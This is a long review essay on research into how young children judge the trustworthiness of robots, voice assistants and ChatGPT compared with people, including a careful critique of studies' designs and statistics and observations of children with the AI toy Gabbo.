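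In the second experiment, another 90 children, 30 each aged 3, 4 and 5, first saw three pictures of familiar things. One informant named them correctly, while the other named them wrongly, calling a pair of pants shoes, for example. After that, children preferred whichever informant had been right, and the speaker lost its advantage when it had been wrong. The effect was very large, at more than 2.5 standard deviations on the question of whom to believe, when 0.8 already counts as large in psychology. However, the experimenter also told the children which informant would give correct answers and which would give wrong ones, so they could have succeeded by remembering what she said, without drawing any conclusion from the mistakes. Even with this help, 3-year-olds were less consistent than 4- and 5-year-olds when the experimenter asked whom they trusted.

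### Testing the explanations

The main results look like this when laid side by side:

| Study | Children | Informants each child met | Informants with a good record | After wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 120 in Singapore, aged 3 to 5 | A robot or an adult | Believed equally | Younger children doubted the robot more than the adult |
| Geng and colleagues | 180 in China, about 4 on average | A voice assistant, a robot or a human | All believed | Children doubted the devices and still believed the human |
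| Stower and colleagues | 111 online, aged 3 to 6 | A robot and a human together | Robot preferred | Children preferred whichever had been right |
| Li and colleagues | 90 in China, aged 3 to 5 | A voice assistant and a woman together | Not tested | Children preferred whichever had been right |

Differences in study design explain much of the apparent conflict. The researchers who found that children forgive a wrong human gave each child one informant, and those who found a preference for machines gave each child two. Stower and colleagues never showed children a wrong robot beside a wrong human, so their experiment did not directly test which one children forgive more. The one-informant studies can easily miss a preference for the robot. If children accept nearly every new word from an informant that has always been right, an accurate robot and an accurate adult will both get high scores,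 even if most children would pick the robot when asked to choose between them.

Both findings can therefore be true of the same child, who may slightly prefer an accurate robot to an accurate adult but lose trust faster in a robot that makes mistakes than in an adult who does. If so, she should find it hard to choose between a robot that has been right and a human who has been wrong, because she has lost little trust in the human. In the invented example above, the robot would lead by only 100% to 83%.

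Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, tested whether Canadian children aged 3 and 5 would rather learn words from an accurate robot or an inaccurate human. A Nao robot named familiar objects correctly and a human named them wrongly, and then the two gave different names to new objects. The 3-year-olds accepted names from the robot and the human equally often, while the 5-year-olds learned significantly more from the robot. The results were the same when the researchers replaced Nao with Cozmo, a small robot that does not look human.

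The 3-year-olds' even split could mean that they forgive people's mistakes, or that they weren't keeping track of who was right. No group saw an accurate human and an inaccurate robot, which would have helped separate these explanations. If 3-year-olds had followed the human in that case, their even split when the robot was right and the human wrong would have to come from leniency towards people.

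*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), a conference poster, reports two studies in which informants gestured instead of talking and the robots gave little sign of having a mind of their own. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent human, which makes confusion a less likely explanation for their behaviour. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robot.

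How children weigh a device's record also depends on their age. The shift between 3 and 5 appears with both talking and silent robots, with robots that look human and those that don't, and in Li and Yow's one-informant study. It also matches Tong and colleagues' finding that, when judging people, 3-year-olds did not put knowledge ahead of social qualities but older preschoolers did. *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, an experiment that let children and adults choose whom to ask, found a similar shift a little later. Its 4-year-olds preferred to ask the human, while its 5-year-olds increasingly preferred the device.

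But according to Dolan, Stower and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The younger children in their study tended to prefer the robot, and preference for the human grew with age, especially when the human had been reliable. If children get better at tracking accuracy as they get older, that would explain some of the growth, because the reliable human was the right choice. It would not explain why the youngest children favoured the robot.

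Country explains little of the variation in these results. In one Chinese study, children believed a human who was wrong, while in the other they stopped trusting whichever informant was wrong. The Canadian 3-year-olds behaved much as we would expect from the leniency of the younger Singaporean children. No one has run the same procedure in two countries, so there could still be a smaller cultural difference, for example in how readily children contradict an adult.

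Novelty is harder to rule out. A child who has never seen a robot may pick it because she wants to hear it talk again. Dolan lists this among the limits of the 2024 experiment, along with the use of videos instead of a robot in the room. Novelty would explain why children who had no reason to prefer either informant chose the robot, and perhaps why the youngest did so most. It is a weaker explanation for the Chinese children's preference for a smart speaker, which is a household product, though the researchers didn't ask whether the children had one at home. The best test would be to repeat the task with the same children over several weeks and see whether the preference fades.

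Current evidence suggests that 3- and 4-year-olds hold errors against devices at least as firmly as against people, and often more so. By about age 5, children seem to give more weight to an informant's record than to who or what the informant is. The one experiment that properly tested whether children prefer a robot with a clean record found that they do, but this is the finding most likely to shrink as robots become ordinary.

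### What the pooled robot studies add

In their 2021 meta-analysis of children's trust in social robots, Stower and colleagues studied a different question, whether making a robot more human-like changes how much children trust it. From 414 papers, they kept 20 studies in which children met a physical robot. They excluded studies in which children only watched videos, so most of the experiments described above would not have qualified. The children in the included studies were 3 to 17 years old and averaged about 8.

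The measure was an effect size, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations. A positive number meant that children trusted the more human-like version more. That version could be an expressive robot rather than a plain one, a physical robot rather than a virtual one, or a person rather than a robot.

The estimated effect of a robot's human likeness on children's competence trust depends on the statistical model. Analysing competence trust alone gave an estimate of +0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to +0.41), so there may be no effect. Analysing it together with social trust gave −0.26 (−0.45 to −0.07), which is the basis for the tentative conclusion that human likeness lowers children's belief in a robot's competence. The estimate for social trust was about +0.18 whether it was analysed alone or with competence trust, and was not statistically significant.

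The estimate isn't robust, because it changes sign when the researchers add data on a different outcome. The studies were also so small, with around 40 children or fewer, that they had roughly an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the average one. Stower and colleagues calculate that a study comparing two groups would need about 500 children in each. They rightly call their finding tentative. Still, the proposed mechanism is sensible. A robot that seems human may raise expectations that it then fails to meet, while a mechanical one may benefit from the idea that machines are good with facts.

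Stower and colleagues report that younger children trusted robots' competence more than older children did. This claim rests on a slope of −0.024 per year of age, which may not reflect a change with age at all. The model seems to have no separate starting level, so it forces the effect of human likeness to be zero at age zero. In such a model, the slope will be negative whenever the average effect is negative, whether or not age matters. Multiplying −0.024 by the children's average age of 8.25 gives −0.20, close to the overall estimate of −0.26. Likewise, the slope of +0.020 for social trust gives +0.17, close to the average of +0.18. Stower and colleagues also warn that the age effect is very small and may be spurious.

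The strangest result is that, in the analysis of competence trust alone, children trusted robots that made mistakes far more than robots that did not, by 1.8 standard deviations. The researchers had grouped the faulty robots with the human-like ones, because adults in earlier work had seen faulty robots as more human. The figure comes from only three measurements in two studies. One was the Winnipeg experiment, in which children sided with the accurate robot when they had to find the ferber. In the other, by Weiss and colleagues, a robot in an Austrian shopping mall gave 171 children and teenagers a hint during a game, and its credibility dropped significantly when the hint turned out to be wrong.

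Together, these two studies do not seem to show that children prefer a robot that makes mistakes. A reversed sign in the coding would explain the apparent preference, and so might the Winnipeg children's odd behaviour on the harder tasks. In the combined model, the effect of errors fell to 0.2 and was no longer significant. The claim that children trust faulty robots more should be disregarded until someone finds the effect in a larger sample.

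### Mistakes outside word games

When a device calls a ball by the wrong name, a child can easily notice the error, because the child knows the right name and has nothing else to attend to. Children react less predictably when the mistake is part of a larger activity, or when the robot is giving an instruction.

Geiskkovitch and colleagues tested whose instructions children would follow by having the two robots disagree about tidying up. One told the child to put a basket of toys on a red sheet of paper, and the other said to put it on a white one. The first time, the children split almost evenly. The second time, about three-quarters followed the robot that had named everything wrongly, though this result was not statistically significant. With only 17 children, the safest conclusion is that the wrong names did not visibly reduce obedience. A child might reasonably think that a robot that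 gets the names of objects wrong can still be right about where the toys go.

In *Exploring space for robot mistakes in child robot interactions* (Stower, 2022), 72 children aged 7 to 10 worked with a small robot, Cozmo, on a task in computational thinking, the step-by-step reasoning used in programming. A Nao robot also took part, and in some sessions it made an error. The error did not change the children's trust in Nao's competence, their social trust in it, how much they liked it, how much they told it about themselves or whether they followed its recommendations. Either the children didn't mind the error or it was too slight for them to notice, and the researchers list the way they staged it as a limitation of the study. Even when children notice an error, they may not mention it. Some of the children who met Robovie were too polite to correct its mistake about their shoes.

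A circular explanation is a bad answer even when it is true, because it only restates what it is supposed to explain, as in "it rains because water falls from the sky". In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 heard circular and non-circular explanations from a voice assistant and from another child. They trusted the voice assistant's explanations more, whether or not they were circular, and rated it better at answering science questions. It is generally reasonable to trust a smart speaker over a classmate on science, and the children may have assumed the speaker was the expert. But the explanations didn't contradict anything the children already knew, so the cue that guided children in the word games was missing.

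## Which questions children take to a device and which to a person

Nearly all the experiments on accuracy used questions about what things are called, but children ask devices about much more than that. In one study, summarised in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, 18 families with children aged 5 and 6 received smart speakers. About 24% of the children's questions were about science and technology, 18% were about practical matters such as the weather, and 9% asked for personal information. According to MIT Technology Review, children in research by Silvia Lovato kept asking about fantasy creatures, and assistants often replied "I don't know" to questions about Santa or the tooth fairy. The magazine adds that such replies made the devices seem less trustworthy to children.

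A child with calibrated trust takes different questions to different informants, and children get better at this between about 4 and 8.

### Facts and personal details

*Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two studies with 80 children each. Half the children were 4 or 5 and half were 7 or 8, and most came from white, upper-middle-class families. The informants were a person and a voice assistant that was new to the children. Some questions were about facts, and others were about the experimenter, who had introduced the person as her friend.

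In the first study, the children heard both informants answer, and the researchers recorded whom they believed. Compared with younger children, older children trusted the assistant more on facts and the friend more on the experimenter's personal details. In the second study, 80 other children chose which informant to ask, and their choices changed with age in the same way.

In a conference talk apparently on the same project, *Is the Device Always Right?*, Girouard (2021) reported that the 4- and 5-year-olds trusted the assistant to provide personal information about the researcher, and thought it more like a human than the older children did. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, summarise earlier work as showing that children of this age would rather learn facts from people than from voice assistants. If both reports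 are right, the youngest children nearly reversed the older children's division between questions for a device and questions for a person. A child has to think about how each informant got its knowledge to see that the researcher's friend has had many chances to learn about her and a new speaker has had none.

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch also tested the children's memory, and found that the source a child had believed predicted which statements she later recalled. This could make a device's errors more harmful, because children would also remember the wrong answers they accept. But belief may not be what improves recall, since a child may both believe and remember an answer because it was easy to follow.

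In the second study, children with a voice assistant at home were no more likely to prefer one, and children's choices were unrelated to how much they thought each informant could know. The second result is surprising because older children in the experiments on "Mind" and "Heart" robots favoured the robot that could think. With only 80 children, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

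The evidence on privacy makes it unlikely that young children also keep personal questions for people because they think such questions are none of a device's business. Lauren Girouard (who earlier published as Girouard-Hallam) and Susan Gelman describe a series of experiments in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). They showed children aged 4 to 17, and adults, how a location tracker on a backpack or a dog's collar lets someone with a computer see where the backpack or dog is. Then they asked how acceptable it was to track something that belonged to another person.

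Adults consistently disapproved of the tracker, and some mentioned stalking or theft. Children under about 11 thought almost only about how useful it would be for finding a lost item. They were similarly untroubled by a stranger looking at photos that someone had stored online, although this didn't help the owner. So when a 7-year-old asks the friend about the experimenter, it is probably because the friend knows the answer, not because she thinks the smart speaker shouldn't know it.

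### The device against the teacher

Girouard and Gelman report that by about age 7, children often prefer technology to people, even teachers and other adults, as a source of facts. The preference covers science, current events and predictions about the future. Their essay summarises research that includes Girouard's own, so it does not independently confirm the 2022 studies.

Questions about the future are a good test of whether children think a device knows everything. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would give the better answer about past, present and future events. According to Goldstein and colleagues, children already favoured Google for the past, and as they got older they moved towards it mainly for the present and future. Choosing Google for a question about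 the future can be good judgment, since a search engine will find tomorrow's weather forecast faster than a neighbour will, but it is poor judgment if the child thinks Google can know who will win a match.

*Who Do I Believe?* (Wang, Tong and Danovitch, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which Chinese children aged 5 to 8 were given conflicting answers from different sources. The children overwhelmingly believed the teacher, reportedly even when the teacher was wrong. In an example from iPhone in Canada's *Study Shows Kids are Skeptical About Amazon Alexa’s Answers* (2019), the technological source put Mars's journey around the sun at 600 days and the teacher put it at 700, while the true figure is about 687 days. The news report calls the technological source Alexa, but the paper's subtitle refers to "internet, teacher, and peer informants", so the result is better evidence about the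 internet than about smart speakers.

American children did the opposite in the second experiment of *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*. The researchers asked 167 children aged 4 to 6 whether they would rather take questions such as why it rains to a teacher or to the voice assistant they knew best. The experimenter then read out one explanation from each. For half the children, the teacher gave real explanations and the assistant gave circular ones, and for the other half it was the reverse.

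The children preferred to ask the assistant and tended to side with it afterwards. One child described an assistant as "more smarter than five billion teachers". When the experimenter asked who was better at answering science questions, children chose the assistant if only the assistant had given real explanations. They split evenly if the teacher had given real explanations and the assistant had given circular ones.

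The paper concludes that children often trust a voice assistant regardless of how good its explanations are. This is well supported by the experiment that compared the assistant with another child, but less so by the experiment that compared it with a teacher, where children were more likely to side with the assistant on most questions when its explanations were real. The paper also reports that 6-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than 4-year-olds did, but the figures don't support this. The odds ratio for siding with the assistant was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 2.09), where 1 would mean no difference between the ages.

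Children's history with the teacher, rather than their nationality, may explain why the Chinese children believed the teacher and the American children believed the device. Chinese children do not simply defer to adults, since the 4- to 6-year-olds in Li and colleagues' study favoured a smart speaker over a woman they didn't know. Matthew Johnson of MediaSmarts, a Canadian media literacy organisation, told iPhone in Canada that children trust teachers "because they've learned to trust them". The American children had little of that history, since their teacher was a picture of "a teacher who teaches in your school", whereas the assistant was the one they knew most about. The researchers acknowledge this imbalance, and add that children may have guessed that the study was about the devices and felt they should choose them.

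The two experiments also asked children for different judgments. A child who hears 600 days from one source and 700 from another can choose between them only by who is speaking. The American children heard whole explanations, and the experimenter asked whether they *liked* what the assistant or the teacher had said, so a child could like an answer about clouds without having decided that it was true.

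### Asking without believing

Children sometimes prefer to ask a device but don't trust it more than a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged 5 and 6 choose whether to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo speaker or a person. The children significantly preferred to ask the Echo. When the Echo and the person contradicted each other, the children showed no preference about whose information to trust, though a sample of 30 is too small to rule out a slight one. Children may choose to ask a smart speaker because talking to it is fun, even if they don't find it more believable.

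A master's thesis at Oxford, Mao's *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?* (2025), found a similar split. In it, 107 Chinese children aged 4 to 6 watched a Nao robot and a human, one accurate and the other not, disagree about the names of objects, physical science, life science and mathematics. Children generally preferred the accurate one, most clearly for names, the subject that researchers have tested most. In physical science, they tended to nominate the robot even when it had been wrong, yet they endorsed what the human told them and judged the human reliable. Results from naming tasks may therefore overstate how discerning children are in subjects they know less about.

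Older children can prefer a source they trust less. Goldstein and colleagues interviewed 131 fourth- and fifth-graders in Buenos Aires, aged roughly 8 to 11. Each child imagined having three hours to prepare a science presentation, once on how earthquakes form and once on "blickets", a made-up word. The interviewer asked how the child would learn about each subject, without suggesting any sources.

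In 74% of their answers, the children chose what the researchers call platforms, which include websites and books, and in the other 26% they chose people. Digital sources made up 88% of the platforms, or about 65% of all answers. The children then rated the source they had chosen from 1 ("very little") to 7 ("a lot"). The average ratings were:

| Rating of the chosen source | Platforms | People |
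|---|---|---|
| How much it knows | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| How much the child trusts its answer | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| How much the child expects to learn | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| How much the child would enjoy it | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Each child rated only the source she had picked, so the table compares ratings from different children. The ones who picked people may be more trusting in general, and some may have raised their ratings to justify their choice. Still, most children chose a source that was rated lower than people for trust and enjoyment. The deadline probably influenced their choices. Among the children who chose a platform but expected to learn or enjoy little, about half mentioned lack of time or ease of access.

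Blickets don't exist, so no source can know much about them. The children rated people as knowing less about blickets (4.8) than about earthquakes (5.5), but they rated platforms about the same on both (5.4 and 5.5). They seem to assume that there is something online about any subject, which is reasonable for nearly every real word.

When the interviewer asked children what they would do if they got stuck, 73% of the answers from those who had started with an internet platform involved switching to a different kind of approach, such as turning to a person or taking a break. Among those who had started with a person, 48% would have carried on as before. Goldstein and colleagues collected these answers between November 2022 and November 2023, when few children of this age used chatbots. More children might stay with a chatbot when they get stuck, because they can ask it to explain again.

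### Questions about other people

None of these experiments compared a device with the child's own mother or father. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden did so in a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. They preregistered the study, recording their plan and predictions in advance. These details come from SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026), which quotes the paper at length.

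The researchers tested 35 children aged 6 and 35 aged 8. Each child could use a smartphone to reach a parent waiting in a nearby room and an iPad to talk to ChatGPT in voice mode. The child first chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do. The researchers had told ChatGPT the child's name and interests and instructed it to give age-appropriate answers and ask no follow-up questions.

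The experimenters then presented 21 questions. The child chose who should answer each one, and only that source replied. The microphones were off between turns, so parents didn't know when their child had chosen another source. Seven questions were about facts, such as the distance to the moon, and seven were about the child's own life, such as her first word. The other seven, which the researchers call social inference questions, asked the child to interpret other people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but doesn't say anything.

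The researchers scored each set of seven from −7 (always the parent) to +7 (always ChatGPT). If the score is the number of times a child chose ChatGPT minus the number of times she chose the parent, an average of +2.23 means that she chose ChatGPT for about 4.6 questions out of 7. The published averages convert like this:

| Type of question | Score at age 6 | Questions to ChatGPT, out of 7 | Score at age 8 | Questions to ChatGPT, out of 7 |
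|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +2.23 | 4.6 | +2.09 | 4.5 |
| Other people | +2.74 | 4.9 | +2.83 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | 2.2 | −4.26 | 1.4 |

Astor and colleagues had predicted the results for facts and for the child's own life. They made no prediction for questions about other people, because children might think either that humans understand feelings best or that such questions have correct answers like any others. The children took these questions to ChatGPT about as often as factual ones, and the small difference was not statistically significant. One child explained the division: "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

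That remark agrees with the 2022 studies more than it might seem to. In those studies, personal information meant details about one particular individual, which only someone who knew her could supply, and the Uppsala children also took such questions to the person who knew the answers. The Uppsala study adds questions that are about people but not private, such as what a stare means. The Swedish 6- and 8-year-olds chose whom or what to ask about a stare much as they did for questions about the moon. This differs from the older picture of devices for facts and people for personal matters, which suggests that children would ask a parent about a stare. Li and colleagues did find children more inclined to ask voice assistants about nature than about social matters.

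The difference may come more from changes in the devices than from changes in children. If a child had asked a scripted speaker why someone keeps looking at her, it would probably have apologised instead of answering, whereas ChatGPT will answer. No study has asked children the same 21 questions with an older voice assistant as the alternative, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the technology and how much from the kind of question.

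Of the 70 children, 82% said ChatGPT could make mistakes, and among the 8-year-olds 94% did. Yet 51% of all the children said it knew the most about things, 26% said it and their parents knew equally much, and 23% named their parents. Only one 8-year-old thought a parent knew more. Astor and colleagues call it a "developmental paradox" that children trust the AI more, relative to their parents, as they become more aware of its errors. But this pattern appeared in what the children said about knowledge, while their choices on facts and on other people were almost the same at 6 and at 8. It is also consistent to think that a source is sometimes wrong and still knows more than a parent about a subject such as the moon.

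Novelty probably accounts for some of the results. The 6-year-olds took about two of the seven questions on their own lives to ChatGPT, which could not have known answers such as their first word. If they did so because it was fun to talk to, that presumably affected their choices on the other questions too. The children had also just spent five minutes getting to know ChatGPT, while a parent is available every day. The researchers list novelty and this difference in introduction among their study's limits. They also used a single AI system, recruited a fairly uniform group of families in one university city and tested the two age groups at different times, which makes the age comparison less reliable. They did not ask the children why they chose as they did.

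Astor and colleagues measured whom children ask, which Wojcik and colleagues showed can differ from whom they believe. A child might still believe her mother if her mother and ChatGPT disagreed about a classmate's silence. Astor and colleagues did not test how children respond to such a disagreement, and that is the obvious next experiment.

If children do believe the answers, social questions carry a risk that factual ones don't. As Astor and colleagues point out, questions about other people "do not have a single verifiable answer". What a stare means depends on who is staring and what happened at playtime, and a parent may know both. ChatGPT had the child's name and interests, but it was instructed not to ask follow-up questions, so it could not find out more. A child can check an answer about the distance to the moon but may never learn that an answer about her classmate was wrong. The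 researchers also suggest that children who get explanations of feelings from AI may pick up its vocabulary for thinking about people. This is conjecture, since they did not follow what the children did with the answers.

Older children take personal matters to AI outside the laboratory too. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of Americans aged 9 to 17, as reported by the San Mateo Daily Journal, about half had used AI for information about their health or body and for advice about future goals and decisions. A parent doesn't automatically know the answers to these questions, as she would know her child's first word, and some are embarrassing to ask at home. Only about a quarter of the children said they would ask AI for help with schoolwork before asking a teacher, counselor or parent, though schoolwork is where one would most expect children to prefer a device.

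## Attachment to a device and confiding in it

A child who asks a chatbot about her health has to tell it something about herself, and she may come back the next day to tell it more. This can start to feel like a relationship to her. Social trust then matters more than competence trust and may lead her to tell the device things she keeps from other people.

In everyday speech, a child is attached to a toy if she is fond of it and misses it when it's gone. Developmental psychologists use "attachment" for the bond between a child and the adults who look after her, and a securely attached child expects those adults to comfort her when she is upset. Most research on children and robots measures something closer to fondness than to this bond.

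### How researchers measure closeness

*Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019), the broadest survey of the early evidence, reviews 86 studies published between 2004 and 2017. All of them involved physical robots with some humanlike features, so it does not cover smart speakers. The reviewers define closeness as a feeling of connectedness or intimacy that could grow into friendship.

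Researchers infer closeness from questionnaires and from behaviour, such as how near a child stands to a robot, whether she shows concern for it and how much she tells it about herself. They treat closeness as separate from enjoyment and from perceived support, which is the child's belief that the robot understands her and would help her. In some of the reviewed studies, children became more absorbed in playing with a robot without feeling closer to it, and in others closeness changed while absorption stayed the same. Only one study directly tested whether absorption was linked to wanting to make friends with the robot, and it found that more absorbed children were keener to do so.

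Using secrets to measure children's trust in a device requires a comparison, because a 6-year-old who tells a robot that she broke a vase may tell everyone. Researchers learn more by finding out what the same child would tell a friend or an adult, or by having her choose between the robot and a person. In the 2024 experiment, which offered this choice, children tended to pick the robot over the human as someone to tell a secret to. However, choosing a confidant in a video doesn't carry the risk of telling a real secret.

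Van Straten and colleagues conclude that children's closeness to robots lies between their closeness to people and to inanimate objects. Children enjoyed a game more with a friend than with a robot, and more with a robot than alone. But depending on what the researchers measured, children trusted people more than robots, robots more than people, or both equally.

### What makes a child feel close to a robot

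The reviewers did not pool the results statistically, because the studies differed too much, but they looked for patterns in what robots did and how children responded:

| What the robot does | Effect on closeness | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Responds fittingly to what the child says and does | Rises | Rises |
| Plays the part of a younger, less capable creature | Rises | Unclear |
| Works at the relationship, for example by telling the child more and more about itself | Usually rises | Unclear |
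| Shows or talks about emotions | Rises | None found |
| Remembers earlier meetings | Unclear | None found |
| Has a body instead of appearing on a screen | Rises only if the child physically interacts with it | None found |

Few studies measured trust, so "none found" in the table often rests on one or two experiments. The results still suggest that closeness and trust have partly different causes. A child can grow fond of a robot because it knows less than she does and needs her help, but neither is a reason to believe its factual claims. Talk about feelings also brought children closer to robots without making them more trusting. This agrees with the 2021 meta-analysis of robot studies, in which humanlike features, if they had any effect, raised social trust slightly and lowered competence trust.

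Responsiveness is the exception, since it seems to raise both. In 53 of the 86 studies, a hidden person controlled the robot fully or in part, so it could respond much better than any machine families could buy at the time. This limited what the studies could show about how children would react to real products. The limitation matters less now that chatbots can compose a fitting reply to almost anything a child types, although toys that have to understand a small child's speech still do much worse.

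Robots that referred to earlier conversations held children's attention and seemed more human to them, but children reacted badly when a robot remembered something it wasn't supposed to know. At least some children expect a robot, like any confidant, to be discreet as well as attentive.

### Beyond the first meeting

Friendships take time to form, but 60 of the 86 studies observed children in only one session. Of the other 26, 24 followed children over time and 2 compared a single meeting with repeated ones. Half of all the studies had 27 children or fewer. Only one study took place entirely in a child's home, where a family would keep such a robot.

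A child's affection for a robot after a first meeting of 20 minutes may be mostly excitement. Some of the longer studies provide limited evidence that it is more than that, because children continued to experience the robot as a social partner over repeated sessions, unless they had expected a companion and the robot had disappointed them.

In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (2019), Jacqueline Kory-Westlund and Cynthia Breazeal followed 17 children aged 4 to 6 in their preschool. Each child played a storytelling game with a robot in eight sessions over two months. The robot told some children stories slightly above their own language level, as an older playmate might, and did not adjust its stories for the others.

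Kory-Westlund and Breazeal studied how children spoke rather than relying on asking them whether they liked the robot. They searched the children's own stories for words and phrases the robot had used, and measured how much each child's use of small words such as "and" and "the" came to resemble the robot's. The second measure serves as a sign of rapport because people who get on well tend to start speaking like each other. The children copied the robot more over the weeks. Those who copied more of its phrases scored higher on a vocabulary test at the end, and children whose robot had matched its stories to their level copied it more and spoke more like it.

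This study is some of the best evidence that a bond with a robot can help a child. But a child who picks up language quickly will both copy more of the robot's phrases and score better on vocabulary, whether or not she feels any rapport, and 17 children are too few to separate these explanations. Eight sessions is also little contact compared with a toy kept in a child's bedroom, which the child may use that many times in a weekend.

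### Losing trust in a playmate and regaining it

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) studied how children respond when a partner disappoints them, using a guessing game with 94 children aged 3, 5, 7 and 9 in Milan. An experimenter hid a doll under one of two boxes, out of sight of both players. The child's partner, either an adult or a Nao robot, always guessed before the child did. Each child played with both partners, on different days.

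The game had three phases, in which the partner guessed right, then wrong, then right again. The researchers counted how many rounds the child took to gain trust (copying the partner's guess three times in a row), lose it (refusing to copy three times in a row) and regain it (copying three times in a row again). Each phase had at most ten rounds, and scores ran from 0 for little trust to 8 for a lot.

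Children regained trust more slowly than they had first given it, by about 1.2 points on this scale, and it made no difference whether the partner was a person or a robot. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, scoring 1.8 points above the 5-year-olds and 2.6 above the 9-year-olds. Although the children played with the robot much as they played with the adult, those of every age credited the person with more mental abilities. By age 9, they did so for all five types of ability they were asked about, from perception to imagination.

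"Trust" has an unusual meaning in this game because the partner could not see the doll. Correct guesses looked like luck, so a child who copied them had spotted a pattern more than she had judged anyone's character. A partner who always guesses wrong is just as useful as one who is always right, since the doll is then always under the other box. The measure is also noisy, because a child who pointed at random would copy her partner three times in a row at some point in ten rounds about half the time. This shouldn't favour the robot or the person, but it makes real differences harder to see.

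#### Theory of mind

Di Dio and colleagues also tested the children's theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and believe. In the simpler tests, a child had to understand that a character could hold a false belief, for example about where a ball was after somebody moved it. At least one of these tests was passed by 32% of the 3-year-olds, 75% of the 5-year-olds and nearly all the older children.

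Children who did better on the tests tended to trust both partners less. The researchers think this is because these children realise that their partner doesn't know where the doll is either. That makes sense, but the link is modest across the whole sample (correlations of about −0.2 to −0.4, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Age may account for much of it, since older children pass more tests and copy less. Within single age groups, most correlations were not statistically significant.

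After adjusting for theory of mind, Di Dio and colleagues found that 7-year-olds trusted the robot more than the person by 1.3 points, while 3-year-olds leaned toward the person by 1.0. The 3-year-olds' difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which usually isn't statistically significant, so it is only suggestive. It is consistent with the naming experiments, in which the youngest children forgave a person more readily than a robot.

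#### The bond with a caregiver

To measure attachment in the psychologists' sense, the researchers showed each child pictures of a child being separated from a parent and asked how the child in the pictures felt and what she would do. The 3-year-olds who showed signs of a secure bond tended to trust the adult partner more, especially after the adult began to guess wrong. The correlation between self-confidence about separation and trust during that phase was 0.75, which is very high.

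This evidence came from 17 children, though, and the researchers calculated 120 correlations between attachment and trust. If the two were unrelated, about 6 correlations would look significant by chance. The researchers found 9, of which 8 were for the human partner and 1 was for the robot. Chance would produce about 3 for each. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that children's early relationships shape which people they trust, and it gives almost no reason to think that they shape trust in robots. It can neither support nor rule out the worry that insecurely attached children are the most likely to trust a machine.

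### Gabbo and the child who said she loved it

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what the robot could say or do. The Cambridge project on generative AI toys, AI in the Early Years, instead observed children with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive that composes its own replies using a chatbot from OpenAI. According to Nation News' *Researchers want tighter rules for AI toys for children* (2026), the Cambridge team found only seven relevant earlier studies worldwide, none of which had focused on the young children themselves.

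The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how Jenny Gibson, Emily Goodacre and their colleagues carried out the project. They surveyed people who work with young children, then held focus groups and workshops with some of them and with 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, and had the child draw to help the conversation along.

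The children hugged and kissed the toy and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes five-year-old Charlotte chatting happily with Gabbo about her family and what made her happy, until she said she loved it and the toy replied with a reminder about following guidelines.

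When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked for a new topic. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's and sometimes failed to respond to interruptions, and several children became visibly frustrated.

The toy replied badly to "I'm sad" because it misheard the child, which better microphones and speech recognition may fix. Its reply to "I love you" seems to have come from a safety rule, though only the maker could confirm that. It is harder to say what the toy should have replied. Gibson and Goodacre want limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, so a warm "I love you too" would also have worried them. A good answer would have to be kind to a five-year-old without claiming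 a feeling the toy doesn't have.

#### What fourteen children can show

A toy on sale to families responded to a three-year-old's sadness by cheerfully changing the subject. This single case shows that it can happen, and the film shows how it came about. The researchers kept the study small so that they could watch each child's play closely.

With only 14 children, the study can't show how common any behaviour is. If 1 of the 14 does something, the best estimate of the rate is 7%, but the true figure could plausibly be from well under 1% to about 34%. If none of the 14 had shown distress, as many as 1 child in 5 in the wider population might still show it. The families also came from areas with high levels of disadvantage, and all the children played with the same toy.

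The hugs are also hard to interpret because children hug and kiss soft toys that don't talk. Goodacre acknowledges that the affection might just reflect children's vivid imaginations. To find out what the chatbot adds, researchers would need to compare Gabbo with the same toy switched off. The difference may lie in what happens after the hug. A child imagines a silent bear's replies, so she can make it love her back and it never rejects her, whereas Gabbo gave its own replies and could get them wrong.

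Many parents and educators feared that children would form "parasocial" relationships, one-sided bonds like those that viewers form with television characters. One practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". In the survey, 69% of practitioners said their sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children. These findings show how worried and unprepared the adults feel, but they are only weak evidence of what happens to the children.

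### Older children and chatbots
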